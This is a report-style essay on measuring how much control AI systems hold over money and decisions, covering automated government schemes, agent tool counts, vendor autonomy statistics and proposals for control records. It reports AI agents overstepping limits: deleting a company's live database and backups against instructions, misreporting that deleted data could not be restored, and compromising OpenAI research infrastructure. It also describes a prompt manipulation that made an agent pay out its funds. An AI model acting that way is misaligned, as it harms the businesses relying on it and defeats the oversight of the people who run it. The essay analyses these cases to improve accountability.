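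Governments often let software approve an application but require a person to refuse one. Canada's immigration department has used models trained on past decisions to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. The system automatically approves eligibility for the most routine applications, but an officer still checks other matters, such as security, before issuing the visa. Officers fully review the remaining applications, and the system can't refuse anyone.

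This limits the harm from a mistake, but the software still affects who gets a quick answer. If it clears 400 of 1,000 applications in a day and officers take a month to process the rest, a strong applicant it fails to recognise waits a month, and that delay won't appear in any record of refusals.

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, began a similar trial in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review requests to cover certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, so refusals fall into the category described for bank payments as taking effect only after approval. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to want their clinicians to agree quickly. The doctors who signed Cigna's denials in 1.2 seconds each were also licensed, so it would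 be worth publishing how long these reviews take and how often clinicians disagree with the software.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud, with nationality among the inputs. The model was nominally advisory, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official was not told why the model had given a high score, and so had no way to judge whether the score was reasonable. Tens of thousands of families suffered in the wider benefits scandal, though the model was only one cause. The authority also applied the law so harshly that a small mistake could force parents to repay a whole year's benefits.

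### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was one of the most damaging cases of automated government decisions, and it involved no AI. It looked for people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. If someone didn't supply detailed records, the program divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

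Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for 13 fortnights. The program averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

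Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by contacting employers. After automation, the government went from pursuing about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In effect, the program acted unless the supposed debtor vetoed it, which might require payslips from several years earlier.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

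Robodebt needed only division and a fixed benefits formula. OMB's memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so an American agency could run an identical scheme without listing it in the AI inventory. The EU database would omit it for the same reason. Canada's directive would require an impact assessment, because it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and a Dutch agency could choose to list the program in the Dutch register. Registers that cover decisions affecting the public can therefore include a future Robodebt, but registers limited to systems that meet a definition of AI will include it only if somebody adds a learned model.

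## What can AI agents act on, and how closely do people check them?

The language model inside an AI agent only produces text. It affects anything else through tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model's output calls them, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. An agent's list of tools shows what it can do, and a log of its tool calls shows what it did. Researchers can collect many tool lists from public websites, but nearly all the published figures on actual use come from the companies that sell the agents.

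### Counting the tools

Most large agent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. To let agents use a calendar, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which might contain one tool for reading appointments and another for adding them. Many developers publish their servers, so Stein (2026) was able to count them in *How are AI agents used?*, a research paper for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

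Stein found 73,338 candidate MCP servers by searching GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. He removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

A language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. To check the results, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

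| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

The table covers the whole period. In the monthly figures, action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (*How are AI Agents used?*, a summary on UK AISI's website, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Sorting errors are unlikely to explain a rise this large, because the same model sorted the early and late tools.

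Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools make it harder to record what agents control. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has one obvious use, but a tool that clicks a mouse can order a taxi, delete a folder or approve an invoice, depending on what is on the screen.

### Why a download is not an action

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows that somebody installed a server, not that an agent used it. A software company that sets up a fresh test machine 500 times a day may download the same server each time without an agent ever calling it. Another company might install the server once and have its agents call it a million times.

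Stein also had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose an email server has one tool for reading messages and four for sending, moving, labelling and deleting them. Someone who downloads it so that an agent can summarise their email adds one perception use and four action uses to the totals. The 65% figure therefore depends partly on how developers divide their software into tools.

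The data may also err in the opposite direction. Stein listed the tools of servers created before October 2025 only once, on the first of that month. If a server could only read data in 2024 and gained an action tool in summer 2025, its early downloads still count towards action tools. If this was common, the true rise was steeper than the measured one.

The count also misses anything companies build for themselves. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the server on GitHub. Connectors built into a chatbot are missed too, because they don't require a download. Stein's figures are therefore a minimum for what agents can do. They also lean towards software and IT tools, which account for about 90% of the downloads but only 80% of actual uses in separate figures from Smithery.

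The number of public servers with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the growth in the number of public tools of all kinds, which rose about 36-fold over the same period. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. The figures count a hobbyist's unused payment server the same as PayPal's, and they don't measure how much money any agent moved.

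Stein matched action tools to occupations and found that most of them support medium-stakes jobs, such as computer administration. High-stakes financial jobs stood out because they had more action tools than this pattern would predict. Medical tools were more limited. For example, they could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closer to measuring what agents do. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its language model, Claude. Claude read the context of each call and judged how risky the call was, whether it could be undone and whether a person was involved. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as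 sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure probably overstates the human involvement Anthropic could see. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. "Involved in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving the call. But some of Anthropic's customers may review their agents' work later, in systems Anthropic can't see.

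The 0.8% is only partly reassuring, because it is a share of calls rather than of tasks. If an agent reads 120 files, drafts a reply and sends it to a customer, only the sending is irreversible, so nearly all of its calls are harmless even if the email does serious damage. Long coding jobs also carry extra weight in a sample of calls because they involve many small edits, and software engineering made up nearly half of this sample.

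About 270,000 calls in the sample appeared to have no person involved, and about 8,000 appeared irreversible. The number of calls that were both would be more useful to know, but based on these totals it could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000.

Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic also found agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency or steal passwords. It could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the apparent thefts were security tests.

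### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic knows more about Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action before taking it. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions, and Claude Code then acts alone until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

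Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software, since a programmer can test code and usually undo a bad edit. Approving every step may also involve little real checking when someone has to click "approve" 200 times a day.

The same figures could also mean that people correct the agent less than they used to. Anthropic describes interruptions as separate from approvals, so a user who refuses an action when asked presumably isn't counted as interrupting. Suppose a new user refuses one action in 50, and each turn has ten actions. She refuses something in about 18% of turns and interrupts in about another 5%. Later she auto-approves everything and interrupts in 9% of turns. Her interrupt rate has almost doubled, but she corrects the agent less than half as often.

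Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. They stopped it to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help to carry on by themselves. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to correct Claude or supply missing context in about 3% of turns.

The experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study averaged about five sessions a day. Such people may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and may give the agent harder tasks that need more interruptions. I don't think these figures can show which explanation is right, because neither auto-approvals nor interruptions measure what share of the agent's errors users catch.

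Some turns are also too long for anyone to watch closely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Claude Code does stop to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps, but the agent decides when to consult a person, much like systems at level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

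Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the argument is sound for edits that a programmer can reverse. It is much weaker for actions that take effect before anyone can stop them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

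On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary also lists "significant data loss", but doesn't distinguish permanently lost data from data the company later restored.

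Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the deletion broke the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he called a written confession listing the rules it had broken, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*. The model wrote that text after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. A log of the command, and of what the agent had read just before it, would be much better.

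Interrupting the agent would have been useless, because the call had already taken effect by the time anyone noticed it. Nothing in the software enforced the instruction, just as nothing enforced the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed. A hard limit would have been more reliable. For example, the company could have given the agent a password that doesn't allow deletion, or kept a backup the agent couldn't reach.

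In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted live data belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced an automatic separation between live and development databases, which limits the agent even if it ignores instructions. But this protected only Replit's customers, and nine months later a different company's agent made a similar mistake.

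The public learned about both cases largely because the people affected posted about them online. American companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars, but they have no similar general duty to report a deleted database, so nobody can calculate how often agents cause this kind of damage. Two well-known cases among millions of users could mean that such accidents are rare, or that most companies don't disclose them.

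### Agents with money to spend

The best-documented cases of agents handling money are experiments with small sums. In November 2024 the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and most of the fees went into the pot. On the 482nd attempt, somebody persuaded Freysa that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and the agent transferred the whole pot, worth about $47,000.

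In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It was too generous with discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

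The shop did better later that year with newer models, better cost-tracking software and stricter procedures. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared, but because the software and procedures had also changed, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving away stock, and the business lost hundreds of dollars.

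In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. When the contest ended just over two weeks later, four of the six had lost money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Two weeks of trading in one volatile market is too little to separate skill from luck.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The experiments still show that a small balance is one sensible way to limit an agent that handles money. The agent running the office shop could waste its $1,000 but couldn't spend the rest of Anthropic's money, whereas Knight Capital had no working limit of this kind.

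No one appears to have published a total for the money that agents control outside experiments. In its March 2026 report on how people use Claude across the economy, Anthropic found that the share of its API traffic devoted to automated trading and market operations had at least doubled between November and February. But the category includes agents that only monitor prices or inform traders, so much of this traffic could be advisory.

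### Later figures on delegation

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or the agent had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each message from a person led to about ten actions by the agent.

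This resembles the pension fund that decides which shares to buy and leaves the buying to an algorithm. But important decisions can arise in execution as well as in planning. PocketOS's agent was carrying out a routine task when it deleted the database, so its choice of command would count as execution.

The study also covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. For example, a program might start an agent every night at 2 a.m. to update a company's servers. That probably involves less human control than most sessions in the study.

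Some of Anthropic's figures point towards less delegation. According to its March report, automation, in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, fell sharply in API traffic between November and February, even as the trading workflows grew. People who had used the Claude chatbot for at least six months were also more likely than newer users to work on a task with Claude step by step rather than simply hand it over. Experienced Claude Code users do roughly the opposite with approvals.

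The product itself may explain part of this. In June 2026, Anthropic compared similar work across its products. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages in the chatbot or Cowork, its agent for general office work, but only one message from the user in Claude Code. The gap in autonomy shrank but remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model. So a product's design can change how much people delegate, even if the model is no more capable.

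Anthropic has also let three outside research groups study this data. The groups chose their own questions, and Claude answered them using samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. The consequential tasks often involved professional guidance, such as legal or financial questions, and people who ask for such guidance may still make the decision themselves.

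The samples left out business and API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), so they can't show how a company's own agents behave. The appendix also warns about labels assigned by a model. If researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's figures on human involvement, irreversible actions and who made each decision rely on such labels, though some categories allow an answer such as "not inferable", and Anthropic checked some results against other data. Its figures on auto-approval, interruptions and turn length don't rely on labels assigned by a model.

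OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports comparable figures for Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figures show that people give agents large jobs, but they don't measure how carefully people check the results.

Estimates of how much people use agents also depend on whether they count users or output. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, at organisations outside OpenAI, around 17% of active users used Codex, but it produced 63% of the output tokens (small pieces of text). An agent working for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Neither figure measures how many decisions people have handed over to agents.

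### What AI companies hand over in their own research

Inside OpenAI, Codex produces 99.8% of output tokens. The company's researchers face few of the obstacles that slow other organisations down, such as cost or lack of training, so what they delegate may be an early example of what others will delegate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. By October it was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

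Nobody could follow that much work step by step, so how often the agents succeed without help matters a good deal. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives estimates:

| Research tasks | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
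| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% of those that involved launching a run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appeared finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

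OpenAI warned that part of the improvement in agents' success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae. If researchers learn to give agents only the tasks agents do well, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

A success rate also doesn't measure control. An agent that monitors a training run and alerts a researcher to a problem is advising, while one that stops and restarts the run is acting alone. Both could count towards the 79%. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Conversely, a researcher may leave an agent to work alone on a task it fails three times out of four, because bad results are easy to discard.

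OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In a separate breakdown of what its agents write, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text. That fraction doesn't measure how much the agents influence big decisions, because one sentence recommending that a team abandon a project could matter more than 50,000 words of code.

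The researchers' accounts of where ideas came from are more informative. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on it credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

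OpenAI's agents have also done things that nobody meant to delegate to them. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A list of the tasks researchers had assigned to agents would not have shown that the agents could reach this infrastructure.

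The pause shows that OpenAI could still take back control, at least for a while, though its research suffered somewhat. It would suffer much more without any agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

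## What should a record of AI control contain?

California counts driverless taxi rides but not how often remote staff help. US agencies list their AI systems without recording whether a person decides. European trade reports identify who or what chose a trade, but not whether anyone could have stopped it. A useful record would bring all these facts together for each system. Ten fields are enough:

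| Field | Why it matters | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Resource or decision | A system can control one without the other | Often visible to customers or staff |
| System and supplier | Shared suppliers can cause shared failures, and fixed rules aren't AI | The supplier can confirm it |
| Mode of control | Separates advising from acting | Partly, from how fast decisions arrive |
| Limits set by people | They cap the damage | Only with access to the settings |
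| Who can stop it, and how fast | Damage may happen faster than anyone can react | By timing a drill |
| Volume and value per period | A count of systems says little about scale | Against accounts or the supplier's data |
| Override and error-catch rates | They show whether reviewers correct mistakes | By testing reviewers or repeating reviews |
| Reversibility | Mistakes matter less if someone can undo them | Partly, from appeals |
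| Fallback if switched off | Shows whether people could take the job back | By watching a drill |
| Date and source of each fact | Facts go stale, and a log is better evidence than a description | By asking for the source |

A system that works in several modes needs an entry for each.

The public can check very little of this record without help, though the speed of a decision is one clue. If a lender refuses an application four seconds after it arrives at 3 a.m., nobody read it. A refusal at noon the next day doesn't show whether a person read the application, because software can delay its response. Checking most of the other fields requires an auditor who can read the logs or ask for a drill.

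### Three invented examples

Here are records for a lender's credit model, a data centre's cooling controller and a travel company's coding agent in September 2026:

| Field | Credit model | Cooling controller | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource or decision | Personal loans up to £25,000 | Fans and pumps drawing 2 megawatts | Live booking software |
| System and supplier | Learned model from a credit bureau, with fixed cut-offs | Neural network built in-house | Agent from one company, language model from another |
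| Mode | Acts alone on clear cases, advises on the rest | Acts alone within limits | Acts alone on test copies, acts after approval on live software |
| Limits | Approves below 14% risk of default, refuses above 20% | Air supply between 18°C and 27°C | Its password can't delete the database or backups |
| Who can stop it | Head of credit risk, in 30 minutes | Any operator on shift, in 1 minute | On-call engineer, in 5 minutes |
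| Volume | 40,000 applications, 36,000 decided alone | 8,640 settings | 30,000 tool calls, including 600 live changes |
| Value | £280 million requested, £216 million decided alone | £144,000 of electricity | £3 million of bookings pass through the software |
| Override rate | 5% of the 4,000 cases staff see | Operators took over twice | 2% of live changes |
| Error-catch rate | 55% (33 of 60 planted errors) | Not measured | 30% (6 of 20 planted errors) |
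| Reversibility | Staff can reverse a refusal but can't recall a loan | The next setting can correct a bad one in five minutes | Engineers can restore the old version but can't recall emails to customers |
| Fallback | Staff can decide about a tenth of applications | Fixed rules take over | Engineers can make about 150 live changes a month |
| Date and source | Decision log, September; error test, June | Control log, September; switch-off drill, March | Tool-call and approval logs, September; error test, August |

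The lender can stop its model in half an hour, during which the model will decide about 25 more applications. But staff could then handle only a tenth of the work, so the lender would have to delay or turn away most applicants. Its authority to take back lending decisions is therefore mostly formal. The data centre is in a much better position to take back control, although its controller acts with less human involvement.

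As the PocketOS deletion showed, a restricted password protects the travel company's database better than a five-minute stopping time.

The record should also give the counts behind each rate. Catching six errors out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 12% to 54%, so the travel company can't conclude that its reviewers are worse than the lender's.

### Counting decisions and counting money

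Suppose a bank's software screens 1,000,000 card payments of £50 each in a day, while staff decide on 100 business loans of £5 million each. The software handles £50 million and the staff £500 million, so the software makes 99.99% of the decisions but handles about 9% of the money.

Now suppose the bank lets a model decide ten of the loans. The machines' share of decisions stays at 99.99%, but their share of the money doubles to 18%. A report that counted only decisions would not show this change.

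Counting only money can hide changes too. If people had been reviewing 10,000 suspicious card payments a day and the bank handed those reviews to the model, control over less than 0.1% of the money would move from people to the model. But 10,000 customers a day would lose a human reviewer, and a blocked £50 payment may be somebody's food for the week. Organisations should therefore report both the share of decisions and the share of money that AI controls, and report refusals separately from approvals.

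Records also need to count each payment once. If a £50 payment passes through a fraud model, a sanctions filter and a check on the customer's balance, adding the three systems' totals counts it as £150.

Money that an AI system allocates shouldn't be added to money that it could only put at risk. The credit model decides who gets £216 million, while the coding agent could interrupt £3 million of bookings but doesn't spend that money.

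### Event logs

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep much of the information this record needs. Under *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

The rule gives a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd, and not for systems used by lenders or employers. The biometric systems' logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

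According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Outside finance, six months may be too short, because the log may be gone by the time a rejected job applicant finds evidence of a mistake seven months later.

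According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, the logging rule starts in December 2027 along with the Act's other high-risk rules, except for AI in regulated products, where it starts on 2 August 2028.

Of the three invented systems, probably only the one that assesses people's creditworthiness would have to comply. The Act treats that use as high-risk, though it exempts fraud detection. Under this year's amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only to optimise performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That probably excludes a cooling controller that only saves energy. A coding agent isn't usually high-risk either, even if it can take a company's website offline.

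Even a thorough log may not show who made a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record the system's inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. It proposes also recording each point where authority passes between person and machine, the checks people carried out, and who was responsible for the final decision. It also proposes comparing the system's declared role with its observed one.

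An ordinary log for a borderline loan might contain a risk of 17%, a time and a refusal. The longer version would show that the case went to an underwriter at 10:02, and that she opened the applicant's bank statements and entered her decision at 10:14. An auditor could use this to fill in the mode and the override rate, but would still need a separate test to measure the error-catch rate.

Technical standards may make logs more consistent. In mid-2026 ISO, the international standards body, was finalising a standard for AI logging. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft calls for designers to link log entries to data flows and governance controls so that people can audit a system's behaviour.

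### Identifiers for agents

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of its coding agent overnight under the same account, and one copy damages a customer database. The log shows which account sent the command, but not which copy sent it or what that copy was working on.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent, its own identifier. The ID would contain or link to information such as the organisation running the agent, the agent's safety tests and any earlier incidents. It works somewhat like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could link back to the original agent.

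A model's name or version isn't enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents can run on identical model weights and come from the same release. Where an identifier needs to work depends on who uses it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. A company can use local identifiers for its own record, but a bank investigating a payment from someone else's agent needs a global one.

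Chan and colleagues describe three ways an ID could mislead: someone could alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and encryption can address much of this. But a signature only proves who issued an ID, so the recipient still has to trust that the issuer's information is true.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That seems sensible, but a count based on IDs would then miss agents whose owners don't want them counted.

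### The AI Agent Index

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 prominent agents with 45 fields each. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

The index already covers some of what a record of control needs. Developers of 20 of the agents document a way to pause or stop them, while four agents run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole system. A company with 50 agents may hesitate to stop them all when only one is misbehaving.

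Seven agents have stable, published details that websites can use to recognise them, and six imitate ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

But the index describes products, and the same product can have different amounts of control at different companies. HubSpot's agents need approval to act by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents act without it. A record of control therefore has to come from the customer, or from a supplier that can see the customer's settings.

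Staufer and colleagues also relied on public documents and didn't run tests, so the index doesn't show whether a stop button works. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. The index excludes agents that companies use only internally, such as those inside AI laboratories.

### Scoring autonomy from code

An agent's code can show some of what its documentation leaves out. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They looked for particular settings in the code and used them to rate each application on five attributes:

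| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher | Applications rated "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Can't directly change the machine it runs on | Can reach the internet and that machine | 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit | 3 |
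| Human involvement | Always consults a person | Asks a person when to stop | Never consults a person | 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0 |

To assess human involvement, for example, the reviewer checks the "human_input_mode" setting. "ALWAYS" gets the lowest rating, "TERMINATE" the middle one and "NEVER" the highest. Three researchers rated every application and then reached a consensus.

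The method takes few resources, and nobody has to run a possibly dangerous agent to use it. The three researchers' agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But it was only 0.30 for actions, arguably the most important attribute here, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a reviewer has to find and understand.

Settings can also mean less than their names suggest. An agent set to "ALWAYS" asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. The agent then acts unless someone vetoes the step, which gives the software much more control than the lowest rating implies.

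Some limits aren't in the agent's code. The travel company's agent can't delete the database because its password doesn't permit it, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's code could miss this. Reading the code also doesn't reveal how carefully anyone reads the agent's requests. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing code ratings with tests of running agents, and using AI to grade many more applications. For a record of control, the ratings would be a useful check on what a company says about the mode and the limits, provided the company lets someone read the code.

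### Objections to keeping and publishing records

Companies already complain about the cost of AI rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's changes are mostly cosmetic. Legislators concede part of this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

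A short, fixed template would avoid some of that uncertainty. A bank with 39 AI use cases, the 2024 median for large British banks, would need 78 working days a year to spend half a day on each record every quarter, or about a third of one employee's time. Measuring the error-catch rate takes far longer, since a single blind review can take hundreds of hours. It therefore makes sense to require that measurement only where a system makes decisions about a lot of money or seriously affects people, and to accept "not measured" elsewhere.

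Cutting paperwork can also remove the most useful information. Under the amended list of fields on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, suppliers no longer have to summarise why they consider a registered system exempt from the high-risk rules; they only have to name the legal condition they rely on. This saves suppliers from writing a paragraph per system but makes doubtful exemptions harder to spot.

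Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some fields than for keeping no record. A record doesn't need to include a model's weights or training data, but competitors could still learn from a lender's cut-offs and monthly volume. Fraudsters could exploit the payment size below which a bank's model never intervenes, and a saboteur could use a list of who can stop a power plant's software and how long that takes.

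Staufer and colleagues also faced the security objection, and replied that they published only information that was already public. That reply doesn't apply to a full record of control, because most of the information in it isn't public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns of a similar risk with identifiers, which attackers could use to target particular agents and their users.

Organisations could file the full record confidentially with a regulator, which would then publish totals. Readers might learn that software alone decided 2.1 million of the 2.4 million loan applications in a quarter, without learning any lender's cut-offs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly suggests using agent identifiers to produce summary statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

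The AI Act provides for the confidential part of such a record. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the EU database's closed section for police and migration systems. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Neither that page nor the Commission's *Article 71* page, which covers public access, requires anyone to publish totals from the closed section. Totals wouldn't be very informative anyway, because the database has no fields for volume, value, override rates or fallbacks.

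Totals can reveal a firm's confidential figures when only a few firms contribute. If two lenders make up a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A regulator would need to combine small groups before publishing, which may leave little to publish in a concentrated industry.

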